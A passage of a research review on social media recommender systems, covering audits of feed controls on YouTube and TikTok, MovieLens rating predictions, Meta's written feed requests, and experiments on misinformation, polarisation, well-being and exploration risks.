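Low use doesn't show that people are content with what they get. A 2021 Meta document, which Massachusetts later quoted in a lawsuit against the company, compared two defaults for a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When people had to opt in, 0.72% hid the counts. When the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. If the two groups were alike, about 1% of people wanted the counts hidden enough to act, 65% wanted them visible enough to act, and the remaining 34% kept whatever Meta had chosen. (This setting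 affects what a post looks like, not how it ranks, but there is little reason to expect people to be more diligent about ranking.)

The share of people who have ever used a control is higher. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that about 29% of a sample of 27,000 Kuaishou users had given negative feedback, such as "do not recommend", on at least one video. The median user had watched 4,623 videos over the period studied. So a fairly large minority uses these buttons occasionally, but the ranker still gets almost no negative feedback per video.

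Many people don't know the buttons exist. For *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) surveyed American adults who use YouTube. About 44% had never heard of its "Not interested" button, and 65% had never heard of "Don't recommend channel". Among people who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it. These are self-reports from an online panel, but they suggest that the main obstacle is finding the button, not a lack of interest. One platform at the workshop had increased participation as much as tenfold with methods such as prompting people or putting the control on every item.

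### Two audits of YouTube's buttons

The browser maker Mozilla tested YouTube's buttons between December 2021 and June 2022. Volunteers installed a browser extension that, according to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, assigned each person at random to one of six groups. For five of the groups, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos. In four of these, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own signals, such as "Dislike" or "Not interested", and in the fifth it sent nothing. The sixth group had no extra button. The design is strong because the first five groups saw the same button and differed only in what YouTube received.

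Mozilla studied 22,722 people, who received 568 million recommendations and rejected 30,314 videos. It paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube recommended to that person afterwards. Research assistants judged about 44,000 of these pairs, marking a recommendation as "bad" if it was too similar to the rejected video. A model trained on their judgments estimated which of the other recommendations were bad.

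Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that YouTube's most effective button prevented 43% of bad recommendations and the least effective prevented 11%. Without any feedback, about 2.3% of pairs were bad, so a 43% cut would leave about 1.3%. Mozilla concluded that the controls were inadequate. DataEthics.eu's *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective* reports that 39.3% of respondents to Mozilla's survey felt the controls had made no difference.

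YouTube objected to Mozilla's definition of a bad recommendation. *The 'You' in YouTube matters very little* reports a spokesperson's reply that "Not interested" removes one video and "Don't recommend channel" removes one channel. She added that YouTube avoids filtering out whole topics or viewpoints because this could create echo chambers. Mozilla accepts that one press of a button perhaps shouldn't suppress a topic permanently, and that what people watch afterwards may justify similar recommendations. A press is also ambiguous, because someone who rejects a horror clip may dislike horror, dislike that channel or have already seen the clip.

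In August 2022, Liu and colleagues used bots instead of volunteers. Each bot watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics, then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic with a single method. A bot using "Not interested", for example, pressed the button on the first matching video on its homepage, refreshed the page and repeated. The table compares the two audits.

| Button | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
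|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% to 45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

"Not interested" was the weakest button in Mozilla's audit and the strongest in the audit by Liu and colleagues. Repeated use probably explains much of the difference. Liu and colleagues' bots had up to 40 chances to press the button on a single topic and watched nothing else between presses. Mozilla's volunteers who rejected anything averaged about five rejections each, spread over any number of topics, and went on watching YouTube as usual. Mozilla also counted recommendations in the sidebar beside a playing video, where Liu and colleagues found no significant effect from any button. Liu and colleagues' sample was small, with five bots for each combination of button and topic and ten homepage recommendations from each bot.

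Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" nearly cleared the topic for the bots, which is hard to reconcile with YouTube's statement that the button removes only one video. But Mozilla's experiment is the better guide to what an ordinary user can expect. In Liu and colleagues' survey, people who had used the buttons rated "Don't recommend channel" 4.1 out of 5 for effectiveness and "Not interested" 3.4, the same order Mozilla found.

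In *Meager and inadequate*, Mozilla also tested whether a more convenient button would get more use. People with the one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for people who had only YouTube's own menus. A few very active volunteers made this difference too noisy to be statistically significant. Among people who gave feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, a significant difference. The extra button didn't reduce how much people watched.

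### TikTok's button, and what happens after a relapse

In most tests with bots, no two accounts have quite the same past. Kaplan and colleagues solved this problem in their audit of TikTok by recording the data that one account sent as it watched videos, then sending the same data from new accounts. TikTok then treated the copies like the original, so any later difference between them came from how each copy behaved.

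In a first test with cooking videos, some of the copied accounts kept watching the topic, some skipped it, and some watched each cooking video and then pressed "Not interested". Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that pressed the button. Compared with watching, skipping cut cooking's share of the feed by 48% and the button cut it by 84%, to about the level of an account with no history. The button worked even though those accounts had watched the videos, which TikTok normally treats as a sign of interest.

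Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 longer tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting. The "Not interested" button worked significantly better than skipping in 10 of them. Some accounts then stopped signalling disinterest and went back to watching the topic. The feed "relapsed" if it showed these accounts significantly more of the topic than it showed to accounts that kept up their signals. This happened in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after "Not interested".

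An account relapsed only if it resumed watching, so these results don't show that the topic returns by itself. A feed that responds to renewed watching of cooking videos is working as it should. But someone who pressed the button to stay away from gambling, then watched a few sports betting videos in a weak moment, might want the earlier press to count for more. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the press comes from the reflective self and the watching may come from the impulsive one. TikTok's ranking seems to give the press some lasting weight, since relapse was less than half as common after it.

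Kaplan and colleagues caution that real people are less single-minded than the test accounts in their study, and that a statistically significant change may still be smaller than a user expected. Audits of TikTok also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier studies after three years and got substantially different results. Data obtained under European privacy law suggested that TikTok's recommender may not respond to explicit actions in some audit set-ups, which would make the controls look weaker in those audits than they are.

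### Asking people to predict their own ratings

Buttons mostly record a reaction to something already on the screen. A platform could instead ask people how much they expect to like something they haven't seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested how accurate those expectations are on MovieLens, a non-commercial site where members rate films and get recommendations, run by a research lab at the University of Minnesota.

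From March 2023 to May 2024, the MovieLens homepage showed members a film title and asked whether they had seen the film. If they hadn't, it asked how many stars they expected to give it and how sure they were. The site showed this prompt 3.0 million times, and members left 98.8% of them unanswered. It collected guesses for 26,020 pairs of member and film. About 14% of the members who saw a prompt made at least one guess.

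To check a guess, Chen and colleagues needed a later rating of the same film by the same member. They left out ratings made within a day of the guess because most of these came within half an hour, too soon to have watched the film, and were probably corrections by people who had already seen it. That left 551 guesses by 277 members, or 2.1% of the total. The median gap between guess and rating was 58 days.

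Chen and colleagues compared each guess with MovieLens's own prediction and with three models they trained on up to 33 million ratings. Matrix factorisation represents each member and each film as a list of numbers and predicts how well they match. The item-neighbourhood model uses the member's ratings of similar films. The stacked model combines all the other forecasts with facts about the film and the member.

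| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error, in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Stacked model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Item neighbourhood | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

The guesses could have won merely because members know which films have good reputations and how generously they themselves hand out stars. Chen and colleagues separate these influences with a simple model:

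rating = film's general appeal + member's generosity + personal match + chance

Suppose a film's general appeal is 3.8 stars, but a member usually rates films half a star lower than other people do and takes off another star because she can't stand the lead actor. Her expected rating is 2.3 stars. A recommender can estimate the film's general appeal and her rating habit well, but it can account for her dislike of the actor only if her past ratings reveal it. When general appeal and rating habits were subtracted from the ratings, members' own guesses still had a correlation of 0.63 with the remainder, compared with at most 0.47 for the models' predictions. Members therefore knew something about how well films suited them that the data did not contain.

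Adding a member's guess about a film to the stacked model's inputs cut the model's squared error by 26%, while adding all the machine information to the guess produced no clear gain. Members' earlier guesses about other films didn't detectably help either, so a platform would have to ask members about each new film.

The last column of the table matters most for a recommender, which has to put items in order for one person. The evidence there is much weaker, because it comes from only 77 members. Their guesses clearly beat MovieLens, but their lead over the trained models could be due to chance. For ratings entered at least 90 days after the guess, the trained models ordered films better than the members did, though only 27 members had enough ratings for that comparison. Much of the members' apparent advantage over algorithms is an advantage over MovieLens's algorithm, which was rather poor.

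There is also a selection problem, because members later rated 10.2% of the films they had guessed at five stars but only 0.6% of those they had guessed at one. If someone wrongly expects to hate a film, they will probably never watch it, and the mistake will never appear in the data. Chen and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving more weight to films that had been unlikely to get a rating, much as TikTok weights its survey answers. The correlation for guesses was then 0.75, compared with at most 0.54 for MovieLens, matrix factorisation and the item-neighbourhood model. This is reassuring, but the correction assumes that among otherwise similar cases, people are equally likely to record a rating whether or not they liked the film, and someone who gave up after twenty minutes may not bother to rate it.

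A guess might also influence the later rating, if people remember the guess or like to be consistent. For 238 guesses, members had rated the film at least a month earlier and then said they hadn't seen it, presumably because they had forgotten. These guesses couldn't have influenced the old ratings, yet still had a correlation of 0.67 with them. Matrix factorisation, the item-neighbourhood model and MovieLens's own predictions did slightly better on these films, at 0.69 to 0.73. Most were older, popular films and the members were heavy users, so the recommenders had plenty of data. Asking seems to help most when there is little data, as with films that few people have rated.

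A system could use members' stated certainty to decide how much weight to give each guess. Surer guesses were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.77 for the two highest levels of certainty and 0.52 for the two lowest. But once the model had the guess, adding certainty cut the remaining error by only about 3%, which could be chance. This is because people are surest about films they expect to love or hate, so a guess of five stars already implies confidence, while a guess of three often means "no idea". The surest members were also somewhat too optimistic. Their later ratings fell 0.4 stars further short of their guesses than those of the least sure members who had guessed the same.

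The study shows that people can often predict their own ratings. MovieLens never used the predictions in a live test, so the study doesn't show whether they improve recommendations. The participants were also film enthusiasts who chose to answer. A system could plausibly ask about a few candidates before a two-hour film, but in a feed of 20-second videos, answering would take almost as long as watching.

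### Written instructions to a feed

Some participants at the 2024 workshop hoped that generative AI would make controls more popular, because people's wishes are too varied for a fixed set of buttons and a language model can interpret a request in ordinary words. Others doubted that people who rarely press buttons would write whole sentences. Meta has since launched two features that accept written requests.

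Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm" for its short videos in December 2025 and had extended it to the rest of the app by June 2026. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) explains that the feature shows people an AI-written summary of the topics Instagram has inferred they like. People can correct it by typing topics they want more or less of, and a change applies everywhere in the app. Posts recommended because of a listed interest carry a label such as "From Running". The summary is useful in itself because most controls don't show people what the system has inferred about them.

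Threads, Meta's text-based social network, lets users request changes to their feed in public posts. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), a user writes "Dear Algo" followed by what they want to see more or less of, and the feed changes for three days. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that the feature launched in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, told Technology Magazine that the feed should ideally update within minutes and that posts shown because of a request are labelled. A user who reposts someone else's request also applies it to their own feed.

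Hayes also said that if people engage with a lot of the posts they asked for, the main ranking should learn to keep showing them such posts. The request then works like a short period of exploration, in which someone sees new posts and their engagement determines what happens after three days. If a person asks for more science but scrolls past most of it, they will presumably see less of it again, although the request may have been better evidence of what they wanted.

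This design works poorly for requests to see less of something. If someone asks for fewer posts about dieting, they see few for three days, so the ranking system gets little new evidence about how they respond to the topic. When the request expires, its old predictions may bring the posts back. People may also hesitate to say publicly that they are trying to avoid gambling or diet content.

Instagram's announcement gives no figures on how many people use "Your Algorithm" or how much their feeds change, and Hayes described how Dear Algo is meant to work but not how well it works. The labels on posts don't show whether a request changed the feed, because a keen runner would see posts about running anyway. Researchers could test this directly with copied accounts like those in the TikTok audit. They would use two accounts with identical histories and the same behavior, make a request from only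 one, and compare the feeds during the three days and afterwards.

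## Whether these systems reduced known harms

Most of the tests described so far measured clicks, ratings or return visits. Finding out whether a system did less harm requires measuring the harm itself, for example by counting how often people saw false stories or asking how they felt about their political opponents. Companies rarely publish such measurements. Much of the public evidence about Facebook comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, leaked in 2021. Outside researchers have made some of these measurements with browser extensions, which can record or rearrange a volunteer's feed without the platform's help.

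### False and inflammatory posts

Engagement is a poor guide to accuracy. Half of the highest-engagement Facebook posts about the 2016 American election were misinformation, according to an analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

In 2019 Facebook began asking people "Is this post worth your time?" According to its *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021), the company uses the answers to show similar posts higher or lower in the feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of how people would answer to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

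Cunningham and colleagues take the 12% figure from a leaked document, probably the launch note "Civic Ranking: Engagement-Based Worth Your Time". The note appears in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, a directory by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues. According to a companion article by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, the note announced an experiment to promote political posts that were worth people's time. The note's title suggests that Facebook predicted the answers from engagement, as it later did for Reels.

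The result is encouraging because the question was not about truth. The model had not been trained to predict views of misinformation, whereas the model in the Reels test had been trained to predict the survey ratings. But the published figure has no margin of error, and it counts views of false posts, not beliefs. Fifteen days also gave publishers little time to adapt.

Facebook got a similar result using the small X on posts that removes them from the feed. It used presses of the X in a model that predicts whether someone will dislike a post. Adding the model to the ranking cut the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" by 8% to 10%. Survey ratings of whether posts were worth people's time improved by 3.3%, and ratings of whether they led to useful political discussions improved by 4.3%. Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the workshop paper, says in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking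 Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that people use the X more than other controls because it is on every post.

Cunningham and colleagues date this analysis to 2022, but that is probably the year the document became public, since Congress and journalists already had the leaked papers in autumn 2021. The original may be a proposal in the directory titled "Providing Negative Feedback Should Be Easy", but the title alone is not enough to confirm this.

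A test result can also overstate the effect of what a company later deploys. Gizmodo describes a Facebook test that reduced the reach of posts users would call "bad for the world". The stricter version lowered the number of sessions, so Facebook launched a milder one.

Limits on resharing are cruder and don't depend on knowing what any user wants, but some had larger effects. In an experiment around the 2020 election, Facebook removed reshared posts from some people's feeds. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's CSMaP, reports that this cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, though such content made up only 2.6% of feeds to begin with. The participants also ended up knowing less about the news. A leaked plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, described a month-long test of three limits on resharing in countries at risk of violence,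 to find which best reduced inflammatory content in a crisis.

In another 2020 experiment, replacing personalised ranking with a chronological feed raised the share of untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ordinary feeds use quality scores that protect against such content, and most of that protection is lost when posts appear in order of time. In 2021 Facebook kept its ranked feed but stopped boosting political posts for predicted comments and shares. Two other platforms at the workshop had also changed how they ranked political and health content.

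### Divisive posts on Twitter and X

Posts that attack the other political side can spread because people choose to follow angry accounts, or because the algorithm picks out the angriest posts from the accounts they follow. Milli and colleagues designed their audit of Twitter to separate these two causes. In February 2023 they collected the first ten posts from each participant's ranked feed and the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. The 806 participants then rated all the posts in random order.

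The ranked posts expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random post from the ranked feed would express more anger than a random post from the chronological feed about 63% of the time, and more hostility about 57% of the time. Among political posts, 62% of those in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Readers also felt angrier and thought worse of their political opponents after reading the ranked posts.

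Overall, participants said they wanted the ranked posts slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations.

The audit that Milli and colleagues published in 2025 is strong evidence about what Twitter's ranking selected at the time of the study, because they compared each person's ranked feed with that person's chronological one and registered their hypotheses in advance. It is weaker evidence about lasting attitudes, since participants reported how they felt just after reading each post. Twitter had become X by the time the audit was published, and its ranking has changed repeatedly since.

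Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They gave each post 1 point if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten highest-scoring of about 20 posts. The simulated feed had less anger and hostility than Twitter's, but most of the improvement came from dropping posts by the reader's opponents. It had fewer attacks on the reader's own side but no fewer on those opponents.

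Choosing the less hostile posts when several had the same score largely avoided this problem, and it satisfied people's stated wishes just as well. But nobody used either version of the simulated feed, and the simulation chose from a pool of only 20 posts, about half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

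The study of X users' values described at the start, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain how this happens. It found that in feeds from September and October 2024, posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, but the posts X's algorithm amplified tended not to.

Replies seem to cause much of the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts they agreed with, but they also replied to posts that offended them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but had an outsized influence on the feed. In the weights X published that August, a predicted reply still counted ten times as much as a like.

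The study was observational, so it can't show how the feeds would have changed if X had given replies less weight. The mismatch was larger for Democrats. Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, told 404 Media that he could not say why. X may have more right-wing posts, or Democrats may argue with opponents more often.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies but said it no longer did. According to him, X had recently multiplied the influence of predicted replies by 15 when the post came from a friend, which reduced ragebait "by [an] order of magnitude". If that is accurate, the reduction is far larger than any Facebook test achieved, but the only evidence for it is his own post. X would have achieved it by treating a reply to a friend as meaning something different from a reply to a stranger, which isn't possible with a value formula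 that has one weight for all replies.

Feeds can also be ranked directly by people's values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a prototype that uses a language model to label the values in each post and lets people choose which to promote. The order of the resulting feeds was uncorrelated with that of the engagement feeds. This shows that engagement ranking took little account of the chosen values, but it doesn't show that the new order was better for anyone. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* quotes the X study team's concern that feeds built this way might do little more than reflect personal tastes.

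### Re-ranking real feeds

To find out whether a different feed changes people's attitudes, researchers have to change what people see as they use the service. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) reports an experiment that did this for 1,256 X users during the 2024 American presidential campaign. For ten days, an extension used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down the feed.

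Before and after the ten-day experiment, participants rated the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing less of the hostile content made ratings about two points warmer, and seeing more made them about two points colder, with no detectable difference between the parties. This is good evidence that a feed's content can affect hostility, but ten days is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

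Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and larger test. They invited researchers to propose ranking algorithms, had expert judges choose three, and added two of their own. For about six months around the 2024 election, the algorithms changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people using desktop computers. The main analysis covers 9,386 people, including a control group with unaltered feeds.

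| Algorithm | What it changed | Effect on polarisation index |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts up | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved insults and moral outrage down | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties' supporters should value | Not significant |
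| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 SD |

Polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across all five. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. Polarisation of this kind has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth.

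The average effect is significant at the 5% level, but the study had ten main outcomes. If the algorithms had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant result by luck. The finding is more believable than this suggests because all five estimates are in the same direction and an independent experiment on X found a similar effect. Meta's large 2020 experiments with academics found no effect on polarisation, but they tested different changes, such as removing reshares or showing posts in chronological order.

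The Challenge also shows that an algorithm can reduce a harm without giving people what they want. Participants reported that their experiences on the platforms were slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline was largest for Add News, one of the two algorithms that clearly reduced polarisation, and for Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news is unpleasant, that people may dislike content that contradicts their assumptions, and that the added posts may have displaced ones they valued.

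The algorithm that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation without making people's experiences significantly worse, so reducing polarisation doesn't always conflict with giving people a good experience. But all five algorithms had a fixed objective, just as an engagement ranker does. The researchers decided that less polarisation was desirable and chose the kinds of posts they expected to reduce it. None of the algorithms was designed to learn whether a particular participant wanted that change.

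### Unwanted experiences, well-being and compulsive use

Platforms have had more success reducing specific unwanted experiences than improving general well-being. Meta regularly surveyed people on whether they had experienced bullying, nudity, misinformation or other problems in the past week. Such surveys can detect harassment that automatic classifiers miss, because whether a message is threatening may depend on who sent it. In one 2020 experiment, Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe, but had not made bullying less common.

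One platform told the workshop that "a narrow scope works", saying it could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact with strangers but struggled to improve their general well-being. Similarly, when Instagram experimented with hiding the number of likes, reports of people comparing themselves unfavourably with others fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change.

The survey-based rankers described earlier also produced narrow gains, such as small falls in rule violations and reported content.

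In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges with friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a way to improve people's well-being. Facebook later surveyed 100,000 people, comparing those who had the new ranking with a group that had spent six months without it. General well-being was the same in both groups.

If Facebook had split the 100,000 people evenly, its survey would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as about 0.018 standard deviations. An uneven split would have made the survey less sensitive, but the result still makes a large average effect unlikely. In other experiments, ranking changes have usually moved well-being, polarisation and similar measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A change of 0.05 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the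 52nd percentile. The six months of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge also produced no detectable change in well-being.

Averages can hide serious effects on a few people. An average change of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that one person in ten changed by half a standard deviation and nobody else changed. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be harmless for most viewers and dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Several workshop participants said their platforms often saw large differences in effect between countries, age groups, or heavy and light users, while others thought most ranking changes affected everyone in about the same proportion.

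There is even less evidence about compulsive use. Experiments on real feeds usually report time spent, which combines use that people value with use they regret. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, and any of these changes could be good or bad for the people involved. Comparing intended with actual time, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, would distinguish valued use from regretted use.

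### Why null results don't settle the effects on society

In a typical experiment, a platform changes the feeds of a small share of its users and compares those users with everyone else. The comparison cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, including changes in what people post.

Comparing users on a new ranking with users on the old one can miss harm caused by changes in what gets posted, as Facebook's 2018 change shows. CBS News reports that a Polish political party complained to Facebook in April 2019 that the new algorithm had pushed it from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative ones. The party's followers would have seen the more negative posts under either ranking, so a comparison of the two groups would show little or no difference in exposure to the party's negativity, even if the algorithm had caused all of it.

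Facebook's own researchers found that political parties and news outlets were also turning towards outrage and sensationalism. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, told Hendrix that many publishers said they were publishing things they were not proud of because of the incentives Meta had created.

Someone who becomes less hostile may share fewer hostile posts, which changes what their friends see. If those friends are in the control group, the experiment underestimates the effect. Stray and colleagues expect that their algorithms would do more good if a platform used them for everyone, partly because people influence their friends and partly because publishers would have an incentive to be constructive. That is plausible, but publishers might also learn to write posts that a language model misclassifies as constructive.

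The experiments leave open how these systems affect a whole society, which requires a different method because there is no second society to serve as a control. Shaw's *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* uses Facebook's 2018 change to study how news spreads when people's networks become more alike. Shaw concludes that design choices that strengthen echo chambers amplify misinformation and polarisation in news consumption. This estimate is less secure than a randomised experiment because it depends on a model of why people reshare articles, which includes concern for their reputation.

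Null results for individuals therefore show only that changing the ranking one person sees for a few months, while everything else stays the same, rarely has a large effect on that person's general well-being or political attitudes. They do not rule out effects on society in either direction.

### Risks created by exploration

Exploration can also cause harm. A new video has no record of complaints, so a system that tests new videos will show some unsuitable ones before anyone has reported them. Suppose a platform removes a video after five reports, and 2% of viewers report a disturbing one. On average, 250 people will see it before the platform removes it. A ranker that did not test new videos might have shown it to very few people.

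The best direct evidence of this risk comes from Twitter's ad tests, in which random exploration doubled negative reactions but exploration based on uncertainty did not increase them. Companies can also restrict what the system may explore, as MSN did by using only stories its editors had chosen. But these tests mostly measured annoyance, and seeing an irrelevant ad is much less harmful than seeing a video of self-harm.

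Exploration could also find a vulnerable person's weak points faster. Suppose a Thompson sampler treats each topic as an option and counts a finished video as a success. It has shown many cooking videos to someone with an eating disorder, and its beta distribution for that topic has parameters 30 and 70, so it estimates that they will finish about 30% of them. It has never shown them a video about extreme dieting, and its prior for that topic has parameters 3 and 7, which give the same mean. It shows them five, and they finish four.

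The posterior for dieting now has parameters 7 and 8 and a mean of 47%. The sampler would pick dieting over the other topic about 89% of the time. By the usual measure the algorithm has done well, because it found a topic with a high response rate after only five videos. A ranker without exploration might never have shown the first of them. Reducing response uncertainty faster makes the outcome worse here, because the system does not represent the possibility that finishing a video is bad for this person.

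This example is hypothetical, and so is Cunningham and colleagues' remark about diet videos. But they cite work on a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, instead of reducing the average. Such an objective could lead a system to stop recommending dieting videos after the first few, but only if the designers had already labelled those videos as unhealthy. The relapses in Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok audit show how readily a live feed can respond to a lapse, though the audit didn't isolate the effect of exploration.

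A system may also change the preferences it is trying to measure. Standard bandit methods assume that each option has a fixed response rate for a given person and context, which the algorithm gradually estimates. Suppose someone finishes 10% of videos of political arguments at first and 25% after watching a hundred of them. The system may have learned that the person liked arguments all along, or the videos may have made them like arguments more. The log of videos shown and finished could look the same in both cases, and an ordinary bandit would show more arguments either way.

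Experiments on live services show that what people are shown can change how they respond. Google's ad blindness studies found changes in how often people clicked on ads, and Piccardi and colleagues found changes in how people felt about the opposing political party. None of this work tested exploration, and a change in clicking habits or political feelings isn't necessarily a change in what someone wants to watch. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a recommender only observes fixed tastes.

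Among known harms, exploration has mainly been shown to reduce narrowness in people's feeds, by slightly widening the range of topics, though not in every test. Other harms are hard to assess because bandit papers rarely measure them. MSN's finding that people kept visiting is reassuring about clickbait but is little evidence of whether particular stories harmed anyone.

A large platform could measure at least some of these harms. If viewers report 5 in every 100,000 showings and each showing is independent, a test would need about 33 million showings per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in reports. Meta's epinet test had around 12 million users in each arm, so three showings of new videos per user would have been enough.

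## What kept these methods from wider use

Jonathan Stray told Hendrix that nobody has ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. Today's large feeds make some use of survey predictions, quality scores and exploration. But in the same 2024 interview, Ravi Iyer said that engagement still supplied the dominant terms in Facebook's ranking. The other methods mostly adjust the result. Several obstacles have kept them in this minor role, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

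### Launch decisions after one or two weeks

Companies usually test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. That is long enough to evaluate a bandit whose reward is a click, because most clicks arrive within minutes, but too short to evaluate a change that immediately lowers watch time and brings more people back months later.

YouTube once started ranking trashy, tabloid-like videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% three weeks later, but by the third month it had recovered and overtaken that of a holdout group, according to remarks by YouTube's Cristos Goodrow that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If YouTube had judged the change by watch time alone after two or three weeks, it would have dropped the change.

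In an experiment, Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms. The most important terms were those against clickbait and "adsfarm" content. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than other users.

Two companies saw the same reversal from opposite starting points, which is good evidence that a short test can mislead. These results don't show how often this happens. Companies have more reason to talk about a short-term loss that led to a later gain than about one that never did. Both tests concerned quality scores, which rate an item the same way for every viewer, rather than surveys or uncertainty estimates.

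The benefits of exploration are also slow to appear, and ordinary A/B tests understate them because the control group shares in whatever the exploring system discovers. In Google's test of a slot reserved for new videos, viewing time fell slightly, while the benefit to creators' uploads built up over the month. Short tests therefore put exploration at a disadvantage, along with any objective that takes time to show results. They didn't hold back the bandits at MSN, Netflix and Spotify, which won ordinary tests on short-term rewards.

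A holdout can reveal slow benefits, but only long after the launch decision. Iyer said it is hard to convince someone to accept worse metrics now for a benefit that takes two years to appear.

Long tests also need many users. Suppose half of a service's users open it on a given day, and a change raises that number by 0.04%, the gain that YouTube measured for Online Matching. A simple comparison of one day's visits would need about 98 million users in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Averaging over many days and adjusting for users' past habits would make the required number much smaller, but a service with a few million users would probably still be too small to run the test.

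A company could instead judge a change by asking people how satisfied they are with the service overall. An internal Facebook document from 2020 described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions", one of its largest ranking changes, raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. If 30% had given that answer before, the share would have risen to 30.15%, and a test would need about 1.5 million survey answers in each arm to detect the difference reliably. This is a serious obstacle for any method meant to correct the objective, because the team cannot measure precisely enough whether the correction worked.

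Secrecy makes the problem worse for smaller companies. Stray, who organised a workshop to get around this secrecy, said that platforms treat their long-run results as trade secrets and that academics can't run the experiments themselves. So a newer platform may not know that quality terms tend to improve retention. This explanation is plausible, but it can't account for the choices of Meta or Google, which have the results.

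### When people open the app less

The clearest public case of a commercial veto comes from Facebook in 2020. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a *New York Times* report, describes experiments called "P(Bad for the World)". Facebook had asked users whether certain posts were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be called bad. A team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts.

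The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

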